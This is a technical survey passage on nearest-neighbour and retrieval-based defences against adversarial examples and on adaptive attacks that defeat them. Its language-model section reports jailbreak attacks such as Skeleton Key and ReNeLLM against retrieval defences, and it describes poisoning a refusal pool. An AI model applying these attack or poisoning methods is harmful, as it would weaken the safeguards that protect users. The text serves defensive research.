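A defender could instead add clean images to the reference set, hoping that with enough of them, some will lie close to any attacked image. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, assume that perturbations move images off the manifold of natural images, and use the nearest natural images to map them back onto it.

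Because the billions of web images in the database have no ImageNet labels, a network trained on ImageNet classifies each one in advance, and the database stores the resulting probabilities. For a test image, the system finds the 50 stored images with the most similar representations in a late layer, averages their probabilities and returns the class with the highest average. The network still computes the attacked image's representation, but the system does not use the network's own prediction for that image.

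Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. The best version gives these little weight. If $\hat s_1\ge\hat s_2\ge\dots$ are a neighbour's class probabilities in descending order, its weight is

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3$$

When the remaining probability is spread thinly over the other classes, a neighbour with a top probability of 0.9 counts about 27 times as much as one with 0.3.

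Dubey and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with ten steps of PGD, limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length to 6% of the image's. The attacker didn't know about the database and used either the same network as the defence or a smaller one.

| Stored images | Clean | Attack on the same network | Attack on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million from ImageNet | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
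| 100 million from Flickr | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Each doubling of a database added a roughly constant number of percentage points to accuracy under attack. For the attack on the same network, the gain averages 1.8 points per doubling between the ImageNet images and the billion images with relevant hashtags, ignoring the difference in where the images came from. At that rate, it would take about four trillion images to raise accuracy under attack to the 68.1% reached on clean images.

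The relevance of the images matters as well as the size of the database. In databases of equal size, images with matching hashtags gave 1 to 4 points more than random ones. A billion relevant images also did better than 50 billion random ones, although the larger database used more heavily compressed representations.

Growing the database from its smallest size to a billion images raised clean accuracy by 21 points and accuracy under the same-network attack by 17.6, so the gap between them widened slightly. Under the attack transferred from the smaller network, the gap narrowed from 15.9 points to 9.4. Only the transferred-attack result fits the idea that more natural images make up for poor coverage specific to attacked inputs.

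A simpler defence, averaging the network's predictions over several crops of the picture, did nearly as well against the same-network attack (45.6%) and needed no database. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from similar patches of clean images, was the best defence against the transferred attack at 61.8%. It is also a nearest-neighbour method, but its reference set consists of patches.

When the nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong, it often predicted a closely related class, such as Labrador for golden retriever. Such errors may be of little use to an attacker who wants a forbidden picture to pass as harmless.

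The defence is weaker if the attacker knows the method and has the same database. Dubey and colleagues designed an attack that pushes an image's representation away from those of its natural neighbours, and the billion images gave only limited protection against it. They then gave the defender 500 million images and varied the attacker's database. Accuracy fell as the attacker's database grew, and fell quickly as it shared more images with the defender's. The defence still worked when the overlap was small, so it depends on keeping the defender's database secret.

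### Storing examples to recognise attacks

An adversarial reference point can also carry the label "adversarial" instead of its true class. It then no longer takes votes from the class whose points surround it. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a database of clean and adversarial examples labelled this way.

One detector computes the input's representation, picks clean and adversarial examples from a database and connects them with the input in a graph. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each connection, then classifies the input as clean or adversarial. The rule for connecting points is also learned during training. *MARGIN* (2017) describes an earlier graph of clean and adversarial examples that separated the two better than MMD or density scores alone.

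Abusnaina and colleagues report that their detector outperformed earlier ones on three image datasets under six attacks, and that it also detected small perturbations from unseen attacks. That would ease the worry that adversarial references represent only the attack that produced them.

Changing the labels doesn't remove every conflict. In the two-coordinate example, attacked A inputs near (0.9, 0.5) would have only adversarial neighbours, so they would be easy to detect. Attacked A inputs near (1, 0) would lie among clean B inputs, and a detector that sees only those two coordinates couldn't distinguish them. A detector also doesn't classify the input, so the defender has to reject it or pass it on to something else.

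The BEYOND detector in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2023) makes altered versions of the input and uses those as its neighbours, instead of a stored collection. It flags the input as adversarial if the neighbours' representations or predicted labels differ too much from the input's.

### Retrieval for language models

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples placed in its prompt before the user's query, which is called in-context learning. Some systems choose these examples by a nearest-neighbour search on text embeddings. The model generates its own answer instead of taking a vote among the neighbours, so the retrieved examples influence the result without determining it.

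The DARD defence, from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, adds attacked samples to the pool of examples. It is the closest counterpart to DAEkNN for language models.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Its method, Safety Context Retrieval, starts with a pool of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For every query, it retrieves the four most similar requests and puts them into the prompt with their refusals. Once someone identifies a new attack, the defender applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals and adds the pairs to the pool, without retraining the model.

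Chen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They simulated three new attacks, added 100 examples of each to the pool and tried 100 other prompts. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded. The fixed examples are the same set of refusals for every query.

| New attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
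|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

The 50,000 plain requests already gave some protection against older attacks. The success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.5% for an attack that appends a fixed string to the request, and from 33.3% to 15.9% for one that repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, 8 to 16 examples were enough for the search to find the right kind almost every time, even in a pool of 50,000. This is probably partly because prompts from the same attack share much of their wording. They would then lie close together and away from the plain requests, leaving a coverage gap that a few added points can fill. Image attacks have no shared template, and adding references has helped much less against them.

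Every answer in this pool is a refusal, so a vote among neighbours would refuse every query, including a request to add two numbers. The defence works only because the model can judge whether the retrieved examples apply. Average scores changed little on tests of programming (64.4% to 68.0%), school mathematics (70.3% to 69.1%) and general knowledge (unchanged at 63.3%). However, these tests contain few questions that resemble harmful requests. Chen and colleagues don't report results for harder cases, such as harmless questions about household poisons.

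*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, also collects experience of attacks, but uses it to train a separate guard model that writes safety instructions for the model under attack. During training, a library stores each harmful request with the guard's instructions, the response and a safety score. The guard learns from pairs of better and worse instructions. In use, the guard relies on what its weights retain from past attacks, and the system never searches the library. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

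### Storage and time

The methods pay for their extra reference points at different moments.

| Defence | Points it adds | When it adds them |
|---|---|---|
| DAEkNN | One per training image | Before use |
| RAILS | 1,000 per layer in each generation | For every input |
| Web-scale search | Up to 50 billion images | Before use |
| Safety Context Retrieval | 100 per new attack | After someone identifies the attack |

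DAEkNN doubles the number of stored vectors and the work of an exact search, which is manageable for 50,000 images. In the web-scale database, each representation has 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, a billion representations take about one terabyte, and the 1,000 class probabilities per image take another four terabytes. Fifty billion representations would need 51 terabytes without the stronger compression that Dubey and colleagues used. Search time is less of a problem, because approximate methods find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

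RAILS needs little storage but a lot of computation. With ten generations and two layers, it generates around 20,000 points for a single CIFAR-10 image and passes each one through part of the network. Wang and colleagues report a prediction time of just under 0.1 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

The sensing step can spare some inputs this treatment. If $F_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$ and $v_c$ the share of the input's neighbours with that label, the threat score is

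$$-\sum_c F_c\log v_c$$

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If eight of the ten neighbours are dogs and two are cats, the score is 0.36, but it rises to 0.88 if four are dogs and six are cats. With a threshold of 0.4, Wang and colleagues caught 95% of adversarial examples, but 56% of clean images also exceeded the threshold and had to go through the full procedure.

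Safety Context Retrieval's pool would double only after 500 new attacks. Its main overhead is the model that computes the vectors, which needs 29 gigabytes of memory, almost as much as the language model being protected. On one benchmark, total running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The search added 13.3 seconds, and longer prompts added the rest.

### Poisoned references

If the reference set keeps growing, attackers can also try to plant points in it. One mislabelled point close to a chosen input is enough to change a 1-NN prediction. With 50 equally weighted neighbours, 26 such points are always enough. Retraining might dilute a few bad examples in an ordinary network, but a nearest-neighbour classifier uses each stored point as it is, without retraining.

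How easily an attacker could do this depends on where the new points come from. DAEkNN makes its own from labelled training images, so an outsider can't influence them unless the training data are already corrupt. But anyone can upload a photograph with a popular hashtag, and if it is an adversarial example, the web-scale database will store the network's wrong prediction for it. Dubey and colleagues consider attackers who know the database but not ones who contribute to it.

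The memory data in RAILS have a subtler weakness because they come from user inputs. When an attack succeeds and offspring of the wrong class end up closest to the input, RAILS stores them with the wrong class's label. Inputs attacked in the same way later would then have even more misleading neighbours. The MNIST experiment stored and reused points for only one cycle, too few to show whether such errors build up.

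For language models, *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) calls for ways to store, retrieve and verify in-context examples safely. Chen and colleagues suggest a small amount of human checking for the automatically written refusals. This would catch a harmful answer in the pool, but the requests need checking too. If someone reported ordinary medical questions as a new attack, the pool would fill with refusals to them, and the model might begin to refuse patients' questions.

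## Does an extended reference set hold against an attacker who knows it?

A brief search found no published test of DAEkNN against an *adaptive attack*, one designed to fool the complete classifier, including its reference set. DAEkNN's 50.48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 comes from an attack on the underlying network. Adaptive attacks on similar classifiers suggest that this figure is several percentage points too high.

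### What the 2021 test measured

Ren Wang and colleagues attacked each test image with ten steps of PGD on the network's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. They made the added references by attacking training images in the same way, with the same network and, for CIFAR-10, the same budget. The test therefore measures how well DAEkNN withstands an attack that the defender has predicted exactly.

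This attack doesn't use the reference set, so PGD on the network would produce the same attacked images even if the defender added points, deleted them or changed their labels. An attacker who could see the reference set would look for perturbations that still cause misclassification despite the added points.

The 15-point lead of clean neighbours over the adversarially trained network's own output may also have been inflated, because the attack targeted the output rather than the neighbours' vote. Suppose an attacker can fool either the output or the vote on 70% of images by targeting it directly, but images made to fool the output fool the vote only 50% of the time. Testing both with the attack on the output would give 30% accuracy for the output and 50% for the vote, although the two are equally robust.

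Part of the real 15-point difference could have arisen this way, but this is an inference, since the 2021 experiments include no attack on the vote. A fairer comparison would run both attacks on both classifiers and count an image as correct only if neither attack changes its label.

### Giving the vote a gradient

PGD can't attack the vote directly, because a count of neighbours has no useful gradient. If $\eta$ is the distance from the input $x$ to its $k$-th nearest reference point, the vote of reference point $x_i$ is

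$$v_i(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their 2019 attack on the DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

$$\tilde v_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\alpha(\|x-x_i\|-\eta)\big)}$$

The constant $\alpha$, which they set to 4, controls how steep the curve is. Suppose the threshold $\eta$ is 3 and a reference point of the wrong class is 3.2 away. Its real vote is 0, and stays 0 if the attacker moves the input 0.1 closer to it. The same step raises the smooth vote from 0.31 to 0.40, so the attacker can see that it helped. For a DkNN, the distances are between representations, and the attacker computes the gradient back through the network to the pixels, as in an ordinary attack.

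The sigmoid is nearly flat far from the threshold. With the same settings, a reference point 5 units beyond $\eta$ has a smooth vote of about two billionths, and the gradient almost vanishes again. In their 2020 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner therefore minimised a different function:

$$\sum_{i}\max\Big\{w_i\big(\|x+\delta-x_i\|^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\ 0\Big\}+c\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 for reference points of a wrong class and −1 for those of the true class, $\Delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents ties, and $c$ sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. The term for a wrong-class point is positive until the input comes within $\eta$ of it, and then drops to zero, so the attack doesn't use any more of the perturbation to approach that point. The attack also recomputes $\eta$ as the image changes, whereas the 2019 attack fixed it at the start.

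The next table shows how much these details matter when a nearest-neighbour classifier tells a handwritten 3 from a 5 by comparing pixels with 2,000 reference images. It lists the average Euclidean size of the perturbations, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and the total running time for the test. The cell-by-cell method of Yang and colleagues is exact for $k=1$, but the entries for $k=3$ and $k=5$ come from an approximation that checks only some cells.

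| $k$ | Yang and colleagues | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (30 hours) | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | 2.99 (11 hours) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 3.25 (44 hours) | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

For $k=1$ we know the true answer, and the 2019 attack overestimated it by 39%. The 2020 attack was still 11% too high.

Such an overestimate can make a defence look good when it isn't. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the web-scale neighbour search on a small scale for MNIST, with the training digits as its database. The 2019 attack needed an average perturbation of 2.01 to fool it, more than the 1.40 needed to fool the undefended network. The 2020 attack needed only 1.26, so the defended classifier was less robust than the network alone. They did not test the original system on ImageNet and say they can't conclude that it would fail there.

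### Imitating the vote

An attacker can also train a model to imitate the vote. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network that takes a layer's representation and predicts what share of the $k$ neighbours has each label. This network is differentiable, so any gradient-based attack can use it in place of the real neighbour search. It learns the shares as well as the winning label because a DkNN adds up shares across layers.

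They combined it with the basic iterative method and attacked a DkNN with 75 neighbours per layer. The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 5.97%, compared with 16.80% when the same method targeted the ordinary network. The corresponding figures were 10.23% and 17.90% on house numbers, and 12.88% and 16.28% on Fashion-MNIST. In another comparison on MNIST, their attack reduced the DkNN's accuracy to about 6% with perturbations averaging 1.49 in Euclidean length. The 2019 attack had reduced it to 17.44% with perturbations more than twice as long.

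Approximating the kNN vote did not always make the attack stronger. On Fashion-MNIST, the basic iterative method reduced a single-layer kNN's accuracy to 5.82% when aimed at the ordinary network, but only to 7.54% when aimed at the vote. An attack aimed at the vote can be weaker if it approximates the vote poorly.

These attacks also affect the credibility score, the DkNN's check for disagreement among neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack normally produced very low credibility. To reach 0.275 or more, it needed an average perturbation of 3.39, nearly twice its usual 1.75, and people could see features of the wrong digit in the resulting images. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a useful filter on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong. Li and colleagues had already reported an average credibility of 0.46 with perturbations averaging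 about 3.0. The two credibility figures aren't quite comparable, since 0.275 is a minimum for every image and 0.46 is an average.

### The ASK attack

The closest evidence about DAEkNN comes from *ASK*, which much of the same group first released about two months earlier. It compares the input's average distance to the nearest few reference points of each class. If $h$ is the input's representation at a layer and $h_{c,1},\dots,h_{c,K}$ are those of the $K$ nearest reference points with label $c$, the loss at that layer is

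$$L_{\text{ASK}}=-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c},\qquad S_c=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|h-h_{c,k}\|\Big)$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to distance. Suppose there are two classes, $\tau$ is 1, and the average distances are 4 to the true class and 5 to the other. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the attacker changes the distances to 4.6 and 4.5, the fraction falls to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.74. The attack runs PGD on this loss, added up over the layers that the classifier searches.

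Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with clean references and an adversarially trained VGG16. Every attack had a budget of 8 and ran for 20 steps. The table gives the accuracy under attack of the neighbour vote using Euclidean distance.

| Blocks searched | AdvKNN | 2019 attack | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 56.55% | 54.45% | 32.21% |
| Fourth | 53.90% | 49.15% | 34.46% |
| Third and fourth | 57.15% | 54.65% | 39.26% |

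This experiment uses the same architecture, training and test budgets, and two blocks as the DAEkNN experiment without its added references. The networks' accuracy under PGD is also almost identical (31.65% here and 31.62% there). If the two experiments are comparable, changing the attack's target lowers the accuracy of clean neighbours from 46.66% to 39.26% and shrinks their advantage over the network from 15 points to about 7.6. About half of the original advantage would then have come from attacking the wrong target.

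This comparison across papers is only approximate. The ASK experiments used five neighbours, 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and twice as many attack steps, and the DAEkNN paper doesn't give its number of neighbours.

In the same comparison, AdvKNN and the 2019 attack look weaker than plain PGD against the network, since both left the vote's accuracy above 54%. A defender who had tried only those two adaptive attacks would have concluded that targeting the vote makes little difference.

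Keeping the classifier's details secret gave little protection. With cosine similarity, an attack on the third block reduced the accuracy of a vote on that block to 35.1%. Targeting the fourth block by mistake left accuracy at 49%, but an attacker who was unsure could target both blocks and reduce it to 38.6%. A wrong guess about the number of neighbours weakened the attack less. Accuracy was 40.8% when the attack and the classifier both used 75 neighbours, and 46.8% when the attack used only 15.

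### Attacking DAEkNN's weights

ASK would need only small changes to attack DAEkNN. The attacker would apply it to the clean and adversarial reference sets separately and combine the results with DAEkNN's weights. These weights are already smooth functions of distance, so they have useful gradients.

They also give the attacker something new to manipulate. In the earlier example, the five clean neighbours were all dogs at a distance of 4, and the five adversarial neighbours were four cats and one dog. If the attacked image shows a dog, the vote is right as long as the weight of the adversarial set stays below 0.625. The attacker can raise the weight above 0.625 without changing any neighbour's label, by moving the image until the adversarial neighbours are about 0.51 closer than the clean ones. A search of the clean set alone would still return five dogs for the same image.

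It is unknown whether DAEkNN would lose more or fewer points under such an attack than the 7.4 that clean neighbours apparently lost. The added references might also hinder the attacker. Their 3.82-point contribution in the 2021 test doesn't settle this, because the attacker there didn't try to avoid them.

### Exact answers for small $k$

A heuristic attack can only show that a classifier is no more robust than a certain level. For kNN on pixels, mathematics can also provide a guarantee in the other direction. Lu Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, found the smallest successful perturbation for 1-NN exactly. For each reference point $x_j$ with a wrong label, they solve

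$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+\delta-x_j\|^2\le\|x+\delta-x_i\|^2\ \text{ for every } x_i \text{ with the true label}$$

The term $\|\delta\|^2$ appears on both sides of each condition and cancels, so the conditions are linear in $\delta$ and a computer can solve each problem efficiently. The answer is the smallest solution over all wrong-class points. MNIST requires about 54,000 such problems per test image, but quick bounds rule out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.53 to solve.

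One of these bounds guarantees safety without solving anything. To make $x_j$ the nearest neighbour, the attacker must at least cross the boundary halfway between $x_j$ and each true-class point. The perturbation is therefore at least

$$\underline\epsilon=\min_j\max_i\frac{\max\big(\|x-x_j\|^2-\|x-x_i\|^2,\,0\big)}{2\,\|x_j-x_i\|}$$

This bound is never weaker than the margin theorem's, because $\|x_j-x_i\|$ is at most the sum of the input's distances to the two points. It can be much stronger. In the earlier example with A at 0, B at 1 and an input at 0.3 lifted to a height of 10, the margin theorem guaranteed only 0.01. This bound gives 0.2, which is exactly the sideways push the attacker needs to change the label. An attack that moves the input straight towards B, as some earlier attacks do, needs a perturbation of 2.86.

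On 100 MNIST digits, the exact minimum adversarial perturbation averaged 1.491, and the guaranteed lower bound averaged 1.370. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which used a smooth substitute for the vote, averaged 1.616. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 (about 26 on the 0–255 scale), 1-NN had an error rate of 27.06%, a figure that holds for every possible attack within the budget. A small convolutional network, apparently without adversarial training, had an error rate of 81.68% under an actual attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rates were much closer, at 78.25% for 1-NN and 81.85% for the network.

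The bounds become less informative as $k$ grows. For telling 0 from 8, the average smallest perturbation lies between these values:

| $k$ | Guaranteed minimum | Found by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

We can't tell from this table whether using nine neighbours makes the classifier more robust or only harder to attack. The same doubt applies to ASK on pixels. ASK left a 5-NN classifier on MNIST with 76.42% accuracy at a budget of 40, while the exact method left 1-NN with only 72.94% at a smaller budget of about 26. Either the additional neighbours help a great deal, or ASK misses many successful perturbations.

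The difficulty with larger $k$ is the number of cells. 1-NN has one Voronoi cell per reference point, but kNN can have one for every possible set of $k$ neighbours. With 2,000 reference points, there are up to 2,000 cells for $k=1$, about 1.3 billion for $k=3$ and 265 trillion for $k=5$. Yang and colleagues note that $k(n-k)$ linear conditions describe each cell, where $n$ is the number of reference points. For $k=5$, that is 9,975 conditions per cell.

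In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) search the cells without listing them in advance. The search starts at the input and expands outwards through neighbouring cells until it reaches one with a different label. It can ignore any cell further away than the closest adversarial example it has found. For large $k$ they add approximations. With these, the attack found smaller perturbations than competing attacks on various datasets, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest one.

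These exact methods don't apply to a DkNN or DAEkNN. The conditions are linear in the representation but not in the pixels, because the network that maps pixels to the representation is not linear. For now, tests of such classifiers depend on heuristic attacks.

### A target that moves

If a defender attacks the complete classifier and adds the resulting adversarial examples to its reference set, the classifier changes. The attacker then optimises again, and the new attacked inputs follow a different distribution from the one the defender sampled. This could not happen in the 2021 test because the attack depended only on the network, which stayed the same when the references were added.

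In the two-coordinate example, the attacker pushes A inputs from near (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.5), where the nearest references are clean B points. Once the defender adds an A reference there, the attacker pushes A inputs to (0.9, −0.5) instead. The perturbation is the same size, the nearest B point is again 0.51 away, and the new A reference is 1.0 away, so 1-NN labels these inputs B.

With two coordinates, the line from A to B has only two sides, so the defender can soon protect both. But images have thousands of coordinates, and the attacker could make the same sideways move of 0.5 in any direction at right angles to that line. If the defender adds an A reference where one such move ends, an input moved in a direction perpendicular to the first is 0.71 from that reference, so B is still nearer.

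Tests on raw features have let the attacker adapt to the extended reference set. Yang and colleagues added the adversarial examples first and then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the extended classifier. This may be one reason augmentation made 1-NN less robust on eight of their nine tasks, though copies that crossed the class boundary could also explain the result.

### How many references would be enough?

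A defender might try to cover everything the attacker can reach. Suppose every input within distance $R$ of an image should have a reference point within distance $r$. Balls of radius $r$ around the reference points must then cover a ball of radius $R$. In $d$ dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the number of reference points must be at least

$$N\ \ge\ \left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^{d}$$

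A CIFAR-10 image has dimension $d=3{,}072$. For $R=2r$, the bound for a single image is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. Even if $R$ is only 1% larger than $r$, the bound is about 19 trillion, while DAEkNN adds one point per training image.

However, the margin theorem shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't need references close to every attacked input. If the nearest point of another class is a distance $g$ from a reference image, that image protects the ball of radius $g/2$ around it. Covering the same ball with balls half its radius would take at least $2^{3072}$ of them.

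Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result on densely sampled surfaces supports the same conclusion. The covering bound therefore rules out filling the reachable space with examples, but it doesn't show that no reference set can be robust. The bound matters most where the margins are small compared with the attacker's reach.

The ASK experiments offer some evidence that margins matter in representations too. Wang and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image before the attack. All 50 carried the true label for 86.89% of the images that were still classified correctly after the attack, but for only 22.91% of those that were misclassified. The images that survived needed no adversarial references, since they were already deep inside their own class.

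### Regenerating the examples

Adversarial training keeps up with changes in the adversarial examples because it generates new ones against the current network for every batch. Near the end of training, that network is almost the same as the one the attacker will face. However, the defence covers only the kinds of perturbation used in training, and does poorly when the attacker switches to another norm.

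DAEkNN regenerates adversarial examples while it trains the network, but makes its adversarial reference set only once, after training. A defender could instead repeatedly attack the complete classifier and add the resulting examples to the reference set. On CIFAR-10, each round would add 50,000 points, so 50 rounds would leave 2.5 million to search. Discarding old points would keep the set small, but the attacker could then reuse an old attack. Adversarial training also discards its examples, but their influence remains in the network's weights, which affect how it represents many inputs. A reference point affects only the inputs that have it among their nearest neighbours.

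*ASK* defends the neighbour vote by regenerating adversarial examples during training. For each batch, it makes two adversarial versions of every image, one that raises the network's cross-entropy loss and another that raises the ASK loss at the fourth block. The reference points for the second attack also include adversarial examples, which change as the network changes. Training then adjusts the weights to lower both losses.

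Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this defence raised the accuracy of a vote over the third and fourth blocks from 41.0% to 45.9% against the ASK attack with a budget of 8. At the fourth block alone, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.6%, and it fell only to 42.87% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20. The accuracy of the network's own output also rose, from 31.65% to 40.36% under PGD. When Wang and colleagues combined the defence with TRADES, the accuracy of the vote over both blocks rose from 33.08% to 40.05%, but a vote at the third block gained less than one percentage point.

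After this training, the classifier appears to search only clean images. The adversarial examples changed the representation, and none of them had to stay in the reference set.
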